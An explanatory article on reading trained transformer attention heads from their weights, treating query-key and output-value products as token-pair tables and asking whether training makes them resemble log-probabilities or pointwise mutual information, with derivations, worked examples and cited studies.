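# Reading trained attention heads from their weights: query-key and output-value products as log-probability tables

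## What an attention head computes

An attention head is one of the repeated parts of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It brings information from earlier points in a text to the point where the model predicts the next word. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a test case, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. A head's weights, four matrices of trained numbers, determine how it responds to any input, so in principle one can work out what a head does without running the model.

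Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer neural networks, have a standard way to try to read an attention head from its weights. They multiply the weights into tables with one entry for every pair of words, then look up the pairs they care about. Researchers are less sure what the entries mean. One idea is that they approximate the logarithms of probabilities that could be estimated by counting words in the training text. Support for this idea comes mostly from derivations and from small models trained on known data, and is much weaker for the heads of full-size models.

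### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary ($d$ = 768 in GPT-2 small), and the model first looks up the column for each token of the text. This column is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector at the current position into one logit for each vocabulary token, which is an unnormalised score for that token coming next.

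The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

$$P(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. So do logits of 12, 11 and 10, because the extra factor $e^{10}$ cancels between numerator and denominator. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and a difference of 1 makes the token with the higher logit about 2.72 times as probable as the other.

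Training adjusts all the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the training text. A token given probability 0.67 has a loss of about 0.4, and one given 0.09 has a loss of about 2.4. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the objective as maximising the likelihood of the training text, which is equivalent because the probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities.

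### One head, step by step

At position $i$, the residual stream holds a vector $x_i$. In GPT-2 small this vector has 768 dimensions, while each head works in a smaller space of $d_h = 64$ dimensions. The head's query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are each $64 \times 768$, and its output matrix $W_O$ is $768 \times 64$. The computation below omits bias terms and the normalisation of the stream before each layer.

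1. The head forms a query from the current position, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and a key from every position up to and including it, $k_j = W_K x_j$.
2. It scores each of those positions by the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head dimension: $s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$. The division (by 8 here) stops the scores from growing with the size of the head.
3. A softmax over the positions turns the scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. Later positions get no weight, since the model may not look ahead. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three positions would give them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, exactly as for logits.
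4. The head forms a value from each position, $v_j = W_V x_j$, and takes the average of the values under the attention weights, $r_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$.
5. The output matrix maps this average back to the full 768 dimensions, and the model adds the result, $W_O r_i$, to the residual stream at position $i$.

The other heads of the layer do the same in parallel. Each head's average is multiplied by that head's own block of the output matrix, and the layer sums the results. Most descriptions of the transformer make the heads look entangled because they stack the averages into one long vector and multiply it by the whole matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the two calculations are equivalent, which makes it reasonable to study one head at a time. In a standard transformer, a feed-forward layer follows each attention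 layer, works on each position separately and adds its own output to the stream.

### Four matrices, two products

Queries, keys and values are only intermediate results, and substitution removes them. Putting the definitions of $q_i$ and $k_j$ into the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

and putting the definition of $v_j$ into the output gives

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

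The four matrices appear only in two pairs. The query-key product $W_Q^\top W_K$ sets the attention scores, and the output-value product $W_O W_V$ sets what an attended position contributes. Each product is a 768 by 768 matrix with about 590,000 entries, while its two factors together have about 98,000, so this rewriting is useful only for analysis, not for running the model.

Where a head attends is separate from what it passes on. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, store all the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. On the second run, each head is a linear function of its input, because all of a head's nonlinearity lies in the softmax over positions. In a model made only of attention layers, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens.

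The products are also the only part of a head that has a determinate meaning. Let $S$ be any invertible 64 by 64 matrix, and replace $W_Q$ by $SW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $S^{-\top}W_K$. Every query and every key changes, but

$$(SW_Q)^\top (S^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^\top S^\top S^{-\top} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K ,$$

so every score, and hence the head, stays the same. Likewise $W_O S^{-1}$ and $S W_V$ have the same product as $W_O$ and $W_V$. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, proves both facts and counts the freedom they leave: $d_h^2$ dimensions per product. For a GPT-2 small head that is 4,096 out of the 98,304 numbers in the query and key matrices, or about 4%. This sounds modest, but it is enough to rotate or stretch the 64 dimensions in any way at all, and so a single row of $W_Q$ has no meaning of its own. (Rotary position encodings, which turn queries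 and keys by an angle that depends on position, narrow the freedom on the query-key side to a rotation and a rescaling within each pair of dimensions, as Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, sets out.)

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that a common way of choosing which heads to delete can give very different results on two models that make identical predictions. Engineers who want a smaller model sometimes rank heads by the size of the loss gradient on their weights and delete the lowest-ranked ones. Kim multiplied the query weights of individual heads by a constant and divided their key weights by the same constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, and then repeated the ranking. On one ELECTRA model trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, the two rankings disagreed about 4 of the 22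 heads to delete. One of the resulting models classified 94.84% of the validation examples correctly and the other 50.92%, roughly what guessing would achieve. This was the largest gap among 14 such comparisons, so it isn't typical. Even so, the two starting models computed the same function, so a ranking that depends on the difference between them can't measure what the heads do.

Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, pushes the two factors towards similar size during training. Kim found that eight public models needed only mild rescaling (by between 0.837 and 1.077) to balance them. But weight decay doesn't favour one rotation over another, because rotating both factors leaves their sizes unchanged.

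Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, went further and trained a model of GPT-2 small's shape from scratch without learned queries. They fixed each layer's query matrix at the identity, so each head's query was a 64-number slice of its input. The model reached a validation loss of 2.944, the same as the standard model, with 8% fewer parameters outside the embedding. They had to raise the learning rate and halve the attention scores, and they report no repeats with other random seeds. The algebra above does not guarantee this result, because with 12 heads in a layer, fixing the queries also restricts which products the heads can form. The other weights must have compensated for that restriction.

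For these reasons *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats the two products as the canonical description of a head. But even the query-key product can contain parts that have no effect, because adding the same number to all of a query's scores doesn't change the softmax. Morrow gives the example of a bias added to the keys, which shifts all of a given query's scores equally and so never changes the attention weights. In his training runs, the gradient of this bias was zero up to numerical error.

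### Two tables over the vocabulary

A person cannot read a 768 by 768 matrix directly, because the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Tokens do have a fixed meaning, so it helps to express both products in terms of tokens. In the first layer, ignoring position information, the vector $x_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$. Multiplying the query-key product by the embeddings on both sides therefore gives a score for each pair of tokens. Multiplying the output-value product by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other gives the effect of each attended token on each logit. With a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, both results are $N$ by $N$ matrices.

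| | Query-key table | Output-value table |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | $W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E$ | $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ |
| Row | current token $b$ | possible next token $y$ |
| Column | earlier token $a$ | attended token $a$ |
| Entry | score of $a$ for the query from $b$, before division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ | amount added to the logit of $y$ when all attention is on $a$ |

If the head puts only 0.3 of its attention on token $a$, it adds 0.3 times the corresponding column of the output-value table to the logits. In a model with a single attention layer and nothing else, the logits at position $i$ are exactly

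$$W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, (W_U W_O W_V W_E)\, t_j ,$$

where $t_j$ is a vector with a one at the token in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The first term is the direct path, the route from the current token's embedding straight to the logits, bypassing all heads. In deeper models the stream that a head reads also contains the output of earlier layers, and the tables then describe only the part of the head's work that starts from the bare token embeddings and goes straight on to the logits.

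(Some papers, Ferrando and colleagues' among them, write vectors as rows instead of columns. The output-value table then appears as $W_E W_V W_O W_U$, with the attended tokens along the rows. The content is the same.)

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues concede that having the tables is a long way from understanding them, even for a one-layer model. But the entries are far from independent. Each table is computed through the head's 64 dimensions, so it has rank at most 64 and can be generated from two 50,000-by-64 matrices, which together contain 6.4 million numbers. A head therefore cannot produce most tables of this size, and whatever it stores about pairs of tokens is compressed.

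### Log-probability tables

Suppose a language has only three tokens, "good", "bad" and "very". After "very", the next token is "good" with probability 0.7, "bad" with probability 0.2 and "very" with probability 0.1. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30.

| Next token | Probability after "very" | Logarithm | Logarithm plus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.7 | −0.36 | 4.64 |
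| bad | 0.2 | −1.61 | 3.39 |
| very | 0.1 | −2.30 | 2.70 |

A log-probability table contains one such list of logarithms for each possible earlier token, which means three lists here and 50,000 in a realistic vocabulary. Used as logits, the numbers in either the third or the fourth column give back the original probabilities. Using the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 themselves as logits gives predictions of about 0.46, 0.28 and 0.25, which are much too even. So it matters whether someone reports that a weight table matches probabilities or their logarithms.

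One could also count several different tables from the same text. The earlier token can come immediately before the predicted one or anywhere before it in the passage, and the two counts can differ a great deal. For example, "Barack" makes "Obama" likely as the next token. It also makes "president" more likely for many sentences afterwards, though "president" hardly ever comes directly after "Barack".

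Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives $\log P(y) = z_y - \log \sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}$, where the subtracted term is the same for every $y$. The final logits of any language model are therefore log-probabilities, up to a constant. This is true by definition, but only for the sum of the contributions from the direct path, every head and every feed-forward layer. It does not determine how training divides that sum among them. Elhage and colleagues note that a head's entry for some pair of tokens may be close to zero merely because another head attends to the same token and has the same effect. The query-key table is even further from a table of token log-probabilities, because its softmax runs over positions in the text and an attention weight is not a prediction of any token.

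The question is whether the tables of individual trained heads resemble log-probabilities counted from text and, if so, which table resembles which count.

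## Why training could store log-probabilities in the weights

The main reason to expect log-probabilities in the weights is that training lowers a loss made of log-probabilities. In a model with no attention layers, this reason is enough, within the limits of what the weights can represent. With one attention head, the argument also requires an assumption about how the words of a text depend on each other. Extending the argument to the attention scores requires several more assumptions, which training does not enforce.

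### The minimum of the loss

Consider all the places in the training text where the model sees the same context $c$. Let $P(y \mid c)$ be the fraction of those places at which the next token is $y$, and let $Q(y \mid c)$ be the probability the model gives to $y$. The average loss over these places is

$$-\sum_y P(y \mid c) \log Q(y \mid c) = -\sum_y P(y \mid c) \log P(y \mid c) + \sum_y P(y \mid c) \log \frac{P(y \mid c)}{Q(y \mid c)} .$$

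The first sum on the right is the entropy of the next token, and no change to the model affects it. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when $Q$ equals $P$ and positive otherwise. So the loss reaches its minimum when

$$z_y = \log P(y \mid c) + k_c ,$$

where the constant $k_c$ can take any value, because the softmax ignores it.

The derivative of this average loss with respect to the logit of $y$ is $Q(y \mid c) - P(y \mid c)$, the predicted probability minus the observed one. In the earlier example, "good", "bad" and "very" follow "very" with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If all three logits start at zero, the model gives each token a probability of one third, and the derivatives are −0.37, 0.13 and 0.23. Gradient descent therefore raises the logit of "good" and lowers the other two, and it stops only when the predictions match the data.

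*Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (Oursland, 2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues with the general form of this result. Over the whole distribution of texts, the best possible prediction is the one an ideal Bayesian reasoner would make after averaging over its uncertainty about what it is reading. Agarwal and colleagues found that small transformers can get very close to this optimum. On tasks where the ideal answer can be calculated, the entropy of the models' predictions matched that of the ideal answer to within about a thousandth of a bit. The theorem holds for every architecture, but as Oursland points out, it doesn't explain how training reaches the optimum or what the numbers inside the network mean.

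### A model without attention layers

If a model consists only of an embedding and an unembedding, its whole context is the current token $b$, and its logits are column $b$ of $W_U W_E$. At the minimum of the loss,

$$(W_U W_E)_{yb} = \log P(y \mid b) + k_b .$$

The direct path is then a table of log-probabilities for bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent tokens. No other part of the model can store this information.

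In *Bigram 3*, a January 2026 blog post, Liu tested how large such a model has to be. He built artificial languages in which each token depends only on the one before it and the table of log-probabilities has low rank, up to the constants that the softmax ignores. With 10 tokens and a rank of 3, the model reached the lowest possible loss with 3 or more embedding dimensions, but not with fewer. With 100 tokens and a rank of 20, the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss was roughly inversely proportional to the embedding dimension.

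Liu measured the loss and did not inspect the weights, but in this model only one product of the weights, up to the constants, reaches the minimum loss. The experiment also distinguishes storing logarithms from storing probabilities. A table of probabilities made in this way generally has full rank, so three dimensions could hold its logarithm but not the table itself.

In real text, most pairs of tokens never occur next to each other, so their empirical log-probability is minus infinity. For such a pair, the gradient keeps pushing the logit down throughout training, but more and more slowly. Its final value depends on the length of training, on weight decay and on what the model has learned about similar tokens. The derivation therefore predicts a match only for pairs that occur reasonably often in the training text.

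### Adding one attended token

Now give the model one attention head, and suppose the head puts all its attention on a single earlier token $a$. The ideal logits are $\log P(y \mid a, b)$ up to a constant. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(y \mid a, b) \propto P(y)\, P(a, b \mid y) .$$

Suppose also that $a$ and $b$ are independent given the next token. This means that, among all the places where $y$ comes next, the presence of $a$ earlier in the text says nothing about whether the current token is $b$. Then $P(a, b \mid y) = P(a \mid y)\, P(b \mid y)$. Applying Bayes' rule to each factor gives

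$$P(y \mid a, b) \propto \frac{P(y \mid a)\, P(y \mid b)}{P(y)} ,$$

and taking logarithms gives

$$\log P(y \mid a, b) = \log P(y \mid b) + \big[\log P(y \mid a) - \log P(y)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

The first term is the bigram table, which the direct path can supply. The bracket is the pointwise mutual information of $a$ and $y$, which measures how much the presence of $a$ raises or lowers the chance of $y$. Like an entry of the output-value table, it depends only on $a$ and $y$.

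A made-up example has three possible next tokens, the current token "the", and "ship" somewhere earlier.

| Next token | $P(y)$ | $P(y)$ after "the" | $P(y)$ given "ship" | Pointwise mutual information | Combined prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| kitchen | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.22 |
| garden | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.11 |

If the head added $\log P(y \mid a)$ and the direct path still supplied $\log P(y \mid b)$, the prediction for "harbour" would be 0.50 instead of 0.67. "Harbour" is the rarest of the three tokens, and the sum would count its rarity twice.

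*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026) traces this arithmetic to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who combined clues about the Enigma cipher at Bletchley Park by adding logarithms of odds. Their "weight of evidence" is how much a clue changes the log-odds of a hypothesis, and the weights of independent clues add exactly. Coppola treats hypotheses that are either true or false. With many possible next tokens, the corresponding quantity is the difference between two entries in the same column of the table. In the example, "ship" multiplies the odds of "harbour" against "kitchen" by six, from 1:2 to 3:1, and the difference between the entries is 1.79, the logarithm of six.

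### What the derivation leaves open

A head rarely puts all its attention on one token. If the weight on $a$ is 0.5, the entries must be twice as large to have the same effect (2.20, −1.39 and −1.39 in the example). In general, the output-value table should hold pointwise mutual information divided by the attention weight. But the weight on a token changes with the other tokens in the context, so no fixed table can be exactly right in every context.

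This gets worse when several tokens are informative. If each is independent evidence about $y$, the ideal logits contain the sum of their pointwise mutual informations, but the head computes an average. If three informative tokens share the attention equally, the entries would have to be three times as large as with one.

The derivation also doesn't determine which table accounts for how common each next token is. Attention weights sum to one, so adding the same vector to every column of the output-value table adds that vector to the logits regardless of where the head attends, and the direct path can subtract it. A model whose head stores $\log P(y \mid a)$ and whose direct path stores $\log P(y \mid b) - \log P(y)$ therefore makes the same predictions, and has the same loss, as the model in the derivation. However, the same head can score differently depending on whether its table is compared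 with pointwise mutual information or with log-probabilities.

The independence assumption is the weakest step, because language is full of fixed phrases. "Keep" and "in" together suggest "mind" far more strongly than the two words do separately. Without the assumption, the head would have to add $\log P(y \mid a, b) - \log P(y \mid b)$, which depends on all three tokens, while each entry in the output-value table depends on only two. The query-key table can change how much the head scales the column for "keep" when the current token is "in", but not the relative sizes of the numbers in that column.

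When the independence assumption fails, training still fits the weights as well as it can, but the result is generally not pointwise mutual information. The same difference appears between naive Bayes and logistic regression, two classifiers of identical form. Naive Bayes sets each clue's weight from that clue's own counts, while logistic regression fits all the weights together. If two clues always occur together, naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice, whereas logistic regression splits the weight between them. A trained transformer also fits its weights together, as logistic regression does, so tables counted separately for each pair of tokens should match its weights best where the clues overlap least.

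### Limits of rank

Another obstacle is the low rank of a head's tables, at most 64 in GPT-2 small. A table of log-probabilities counted from text could have a far higher rank, and then a head can only approximate it. Wong (2025) points out in *Paying Attention to Facts* that the direct path can have a higher rank than a head, up to the model dimension of 768.

The loss determines which parts of the table the approximation gets right. Suppose the logits for some context differ from the ideal ones by errors $\delta_y$. For small errors, the extra loss is approximately

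$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathrm{Var}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid c)}(\delta_y) ,$$

half the variance of the errors when each counts in proportion to the true probability of its token. Training then averages this over contexts by how often they occur. An error of 1 in the logit of a token with probability 0.1 costs nearly a thousand times as much as the same error for a token with probability 0.0001. With only 64 dimensions to spend, a head should fit frequent pairs well and rare ones badly, and a comparison that gives every entry equal weight would mostly measure the rare ones.

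Wong also gives a small example of how a table can help store facts without resembling them. Astrid was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia, Bernard was born and lives in Singapore, and Colin was born and lives in Malaysia. The model receives a name and a relation, such as "Astrid born_in", and must predict the country. Wong chose the following output-value table by hand, with attended tokens along the rows.

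| Attended token | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born_in | 0 | 2 |
| lives_in | 2 | 0 |

If the head attends equally to the two tokens, the country with the larger logit is correct in all six cases. The table is used to recall two facts about Astrid, yet her entries are zero. Wong concludes that such a table "need not look at all like" the tables of facts.

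The table does look like pointwise mutual information, at least in which country each token is more strongly associated with. Across the six facts, Astrid appears equally often with each country, Bernard always with Singapore, and "born_in" with Singapore two times out of three. The sizes don't match, since Bernard never appears with Malaysia and the corresponding logarithm is infinite. Wong picked the numbers by hand, so the example is not evidence about training, but it does show that the choice of statistic can determine whether a table looks meaningful.

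Some evidence suggests that the log-probabilities of language compress well. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2026) describes large matrices built from a model's logits. Each row is an opening of a text, and each column pairs a continuation with a candidate next token. The singular values of such a matrix show how much each further dimension contributes to it. For the open model OLMo-7b, the $i$-th singular value fell roughly as $i^{-0.536}$. An exponent above 0.5 means the rank needed for a given accuracy stops growing as the matrix gets larger. In OLMo-1b before any training the exponent was about 0.37, so the structure comes from training.

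These are matrices of whole-model outputs over long contexts. They make it plausible that low-rank weights can carry most of the useful information, but don't show that 64 dimensions are enough for any one head. Twelve heads that attend to the same token can together add a table of rank up to 768, so the best match to a log-probability table might appear only in their sum.

### Attention weights as posterior probabilities

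So far the attention weights have been given. The usual way to bring them into a probabilistic account is to suppose that exactly one earlier position is relevant to the current one, and to read the weight on position $j$ as the probability that $j$ is that position. By Bayes' rule this probability is proportional to a prior $\pi_j$ times a likelihood $\ell_j$. Since attention weights are a softmax of the scores, they equal the posterior exactly when

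$$s_{ij} = \log \pi_j + \log \ell_j + \text{constant},$$

where the constant may differ between queries but not between positions.

*Improving Transformers with Probabilistic Attention Keys* (2022) gave one model in which this holds. Each key is the centre of a Gaussian, and the query is drawn at random from one of these Gaussians. The attention weights are then the probabilities that the query came from each Gaussian, provided that the queries and keys have fixed length, the prior is uniform and each Gaussian has variance $\sqrt{d_h}$. The paper used this correspondence to design a new kind of head with several Gaussians per key, not to read trained weights.

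Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, works out what happens when the keys differ in length. The log-likelihood of the query under cloud $j$ is

$$-\frac{\lVert q_i - k_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert k_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = \sqrt{d_h}$ the first term on the right is the ordinary attention score. The second is a penalty on long keys, which ordinary attention lacks. There are two ways to remove the discrepancy. Either all the keys have the same length and the prior is uniform, or the prior favours long keys by exactly enough to cancel the penalty:

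$$\pi_j \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\lVert k_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

In GPT-2 small, $\sigma^2$ would be 8. If one key has length 4 and another has length 8, the longer key's prior probability has to be $e^3$, or about 20, times the shorter key's.

The second solution exists for any keys, including those of a head with random weights. So whenever the prior can vary with the keys, every attention pattern is a posterior in some model, and we can't infer what the head learned from the fact that its pattern is a posterior. Chedid accordingly presents the result as a description of what attention can compute under stated assumptions.

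Coppola's main theorem has the same weakness. It applies to "sigmoid transformers", whose feed-forward layers use an S-shaped function that GPT-2 and most later language models don't use. According to the theorem, each layer of such a model performs one round of belief propagation, an algorithm in which the nodes of a network of probabilities update their estimates from those of their neighbours. The theorem covers all weights, "trained, random, or constructed", because the proof defines the network of probabilities from the weights so that the two computations coincide. Coppola anticipates the objection that this is only a restatement and replies that identifying the two computations with each other is itself the theorem's content. That may be a reasonable defence of the theorem as mathematics, but a property that random weights also have can't be evidence that training stored probabilities.

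Coppola also proves a more substantive converse: a model that computes exact posteriors on networks of a certain kind must have particular weights. In an experiment, a model with about 5,000 parameters was trained on 18,000 random two-variable networks, then predicted the probabilities for 2,000 new ones with an average error of 0.00075. This error measures only the model's outputs. Each network had its own randomly drawn probability table, so the model had to take those numbers from its input, and its accuracy doesn't show that it stored a table in its weights.

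A version of the claim that could turn out false has to take its prior and likelihood from the data. Suppose the token at the relevant position comes from a distribution $R(a \mid b)$ that depends on the current token $b$, while the tokens elsewhere follow their overall frequencies $P(a)$. The posterior for position $j$, which holds token $a_j$, is then proportional to $\pi_j R(a_j \mid b) / P(a_j)$. The query-key table, divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$, should hold

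$$\log R(a \mid b) - \log P(a)$$

plus a constant for each $b$. This is again a logarithm of a ratio, and one can compute it for artificial data in which the relevant position is known. Ordinary text has no such labels.

Even there, the loss doesn't push the scores straight towards a posterior. Oursland states the exact gradient for a score inside the network, which Agarwal and colleagues derived earlier. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's averaged value at position $i$, and let $u_{ij} = g_i^\top v_j$ be the rate at which the loss would rise if that average moved in the direction of $v_j$. Then

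$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}\,(u_{ij} - \bar u_i),$$

where $\bar u_i$ is the average of the $u_{ij}$ under the attention weights. Gradient descent raises the score of a position if attending to it lowers the loss by more than average. It stops when all the attended positions are equally useful, whether or not the scores are logarithms of anything.

*Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (Snell, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the best attention is far from a posterior. It has three positions and three possible outputs, the first of which is correct. Position 1 contributes the logits (0, 0, 0), position 2 contributes (0, −10, 5) and position 3 contributes (0, 5, −10). On its own, position 1 gives the correct output a probability of one third, while each of the others gives it less than 1%. But the head averages logits, not probabilities, and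 an equal mixture of positions 2 and 3 gives (0, −2.5, −2.5), which makes the correct output about 86% likely. The best attention therefore gives position 1 no weight. Snell and colleagues regard such cases as rare. In a translation model for which they could compute the best attention, the position with the most weight under that attention was among the top 5% by individual probability for 53% of output words, compared with about 7% by chance.

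### The order in which the tables form

Snell and colleagues also tried to explain how a head learns to attend to the right words. They studied LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, with a single attention head added for translation or classification. At the start of training, attention is nearly uniform, so every output word is paired about equally with every word of the input sentence. In a simplified model of this phase, they showed that the first update to the weights is proportional to a table of co-occurrence counts minus their average over the output words. Each sentence pair adds $1/L$ to the table entry for every input word and output word it contains, where $L$ is the input length.

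IBM Model 1, a statistical method from 1993 for working out which words translate which, starts from the same count table. It turns the counts into translation probabilities, then uses those probabilities to align the words of each sentence pair. Snell and colleagues propose that the network similarly first learns that "Film" tends to go with "movie", and that attending to "Film" when the output is "movie" becomes useful only after that.

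At the start of this process, the table holds counts rather than their logarithms. In the example of "very", one small step from zero makes the logits of "good", "bad" and "very" proportional to 0.37, −0.13 and −0.23, which are the probabilities minus a third. The gap between "good" and "bad" is then five times the gap between "bad" and "very". At the minimum of the loss, where the logits are log-probabilities, it is only 1.8 times as large. Both sets of logits rank the tokens in the same order, so telling a model that has barely started training from one that has finished requires comparing the actual values, not just the ranks.

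To test their account, Snell and colleagues trained models with the attention frozen at uniform, then ranked the input words by how strongly each model associated them with the correct output. On the IMDB film reviews, the word that a normally trained model attended to most ranked in the top 5% in 53% of cases, against 5% by chance. On the Multi30k translation data, it did so in 31% of cases, against 7% by chance. So the association forms without learned attention and partly predicts which words a normally trained model will attend to.

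A second experiment removed the information in the counts. Models had to copy sequences that each contained the same 40 words in a different order, so every word occurred equally often with every other word. Across 20 random seeds, the models learned slowly and sometimes failed. When the 40 words were drawn from a set of 60, the counts became informative and every model succeeded. This is good evidence that the counts help to cause the attention, at least in these networks, but they are not the only influence. When the task was to rearrange the words in a fixed way, the counts were just as informative but the models always failed. Snell and colleagues attribute this to a built-in bias in LSTMs toward attending from left to right.

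*Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2026) derives a similar order for a one-layer transformer. In its artificial data, each class of sentence has some tokens of its own, such as "cat" and "mat", and shares others, such as "the". Under simplifying assumptions, the output-value and query-key products each keep a fixed pattern throughout training, and only their sizes, $\mu_{OV}$ and $\mu_{QK}$, change. The growth rate of $\mu_{QK}$ has $\mu_{OV}$ as a factor, so when both start at zero, the query-key product can't begin to grow until the output-value product has. Until attention becomes sharply concentrated, $\mu_{OV}$ grows like the logarithm of training time, and $\mu_{QK}$ grows like the square of that logarithm. Neither settles at a final value. In this data, a token like "cat" identifies the class with certainty, so the ideal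 logits are infinitely far apart.

The predictions depend on $\mu_{OV}$ only through its product with the attention on the informative tokens. A model can therefore reach the same loss with sharp attention and small output-value entries, or with diffuse attention and large ones. Vashisht and Ramaswamy show that the learning rates determine which solution training reaches. When the query-key product learned 100 times as fast as the output-value product, nearly all the attention went to the informative tokens. When it learned 100 times as slowly, attention stayed close to uniform, and the loss still went to zero.

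The same effect appeared on real data. In a one-layer model trained on subject-verb agreement, raising the learning rate of the query and key weights a hundredfold increased the share of examples with most of the attention on the relevant words from 42% to 77%. Test accuracy barely changed (92.4% and 93.4%). In a six-layer model answering questions about short passages, the share rose from 13% to 43%, again with almost no change in test score.

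If an output-value table holds pointwise mutual information divided by an attention weight, its scale depends partly on the optimiser settings. The table's overall scale doesn't affect a correlation coefficient, but differences in scale between columns do. These differences arise because the entries must be larger for a token that usually gets little attention than for one that usually gets a lot.

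## Reading the output-value weights

A head's output-value table is easier to read than its query-key table because each output-value entry is an amount added to a logit. For a head in the first layer, reading the column for a token such as "France" takes a few matrix products and a sort. For heads in later layers, the same calculation is only an approximation and can be inaccurate.

### Computing a column

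The formula $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ leaves out layer normalisation, which GPT-2 and most other transformers apply each time a layer reads the residual stream. In its standard form, this operation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{G\,C\,x}{\sigma(x)} + \beta .$$

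Here $G$ is a diagonal matrix of gains, and $C$ is the matrix that subtracts the mean. As Elhage and colleagues point out, everything except the division by $\sigma(x)$ is a fixed linear map plus a constant. It can therefore be folded into the neighbouring weights, which means replacing $W_V$ by $W_V G C$ and $W_U$ by $W_U G' C$, where $G'$ holds the gains of the final normalisation. The table becomes

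$$M = (W_U G' C)\, W_O\, (W_V G C)\, W_E .$$

The head's actual effect on the logits is a column of $M$ divided by two standard deviations, one for the stream at the attended position and one for the final stream at the current position. If both are nearly constant, $M$ is correct up to an overall factor. In the first layer, normalising every embedding in advance makes the first division exact, as long as the stream contains no position information.

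To read the column for one source token in GPT-2 small:

1. Multiply the token's embedding by the folded value matrix. This gives 64 numbers.
2. Multiply these by the output matrix. This gives the 768-dimensional vector that the head adds to the stream when all its attention is on the token.
3. Multiply that vector by the folded unembedding matrix. This gives about 50,000 numbers, one for each possible next token.
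4. Subtract their mean, because the softmax ignores a constant, and sort them. The top and bottom of the list show which tokens the head promotes and which it suppresses.

The third step needs about 38 million multiplications, so a laptop can produce any column on demand, without ever storing the full table.

A token with a positive entry can still become less probable. When the effect is small, the change in a token's log-probability is its entry minus the column's weighted average, where the weights are the probabilities the model would otherwise give. If the most likely next tokens all have entries of 3, a token with an entry of 2 loses probability.

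For heads above the first layer, Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, passed each embedding through the model's first feed-forward layer before multiplying it by the value matrix. The stream that later heads read already contains that layer's output, so this step should better approximate their input. But the choice was partly trial and error, and on Llama-3.1 70B, the largest of their six models, the readings were better without it. Because the feed-forward layer is nonlinear, the resulting table is no longer a pure product of weight matrices, though it still has one column per token.

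### Copying, suppression and other maps

The diagonal of the table shows how attending to a token changes that token's own logit. A head with large positive entries there copies whatever it attends to. In one GPT-2 xl head, the diagonal entry is the largest in its column for 92% of the 132 names that Elhelo and Geva tested. No head in that model exceeds 52% on 436 ordinary words, so this head copies names better than it copies words in general.

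We should expect copying if the table holds pointwise mutual information. A name that has appeared once in a text is much more likely than usual to appear again, so its pointwise mutual information with itself is positive.

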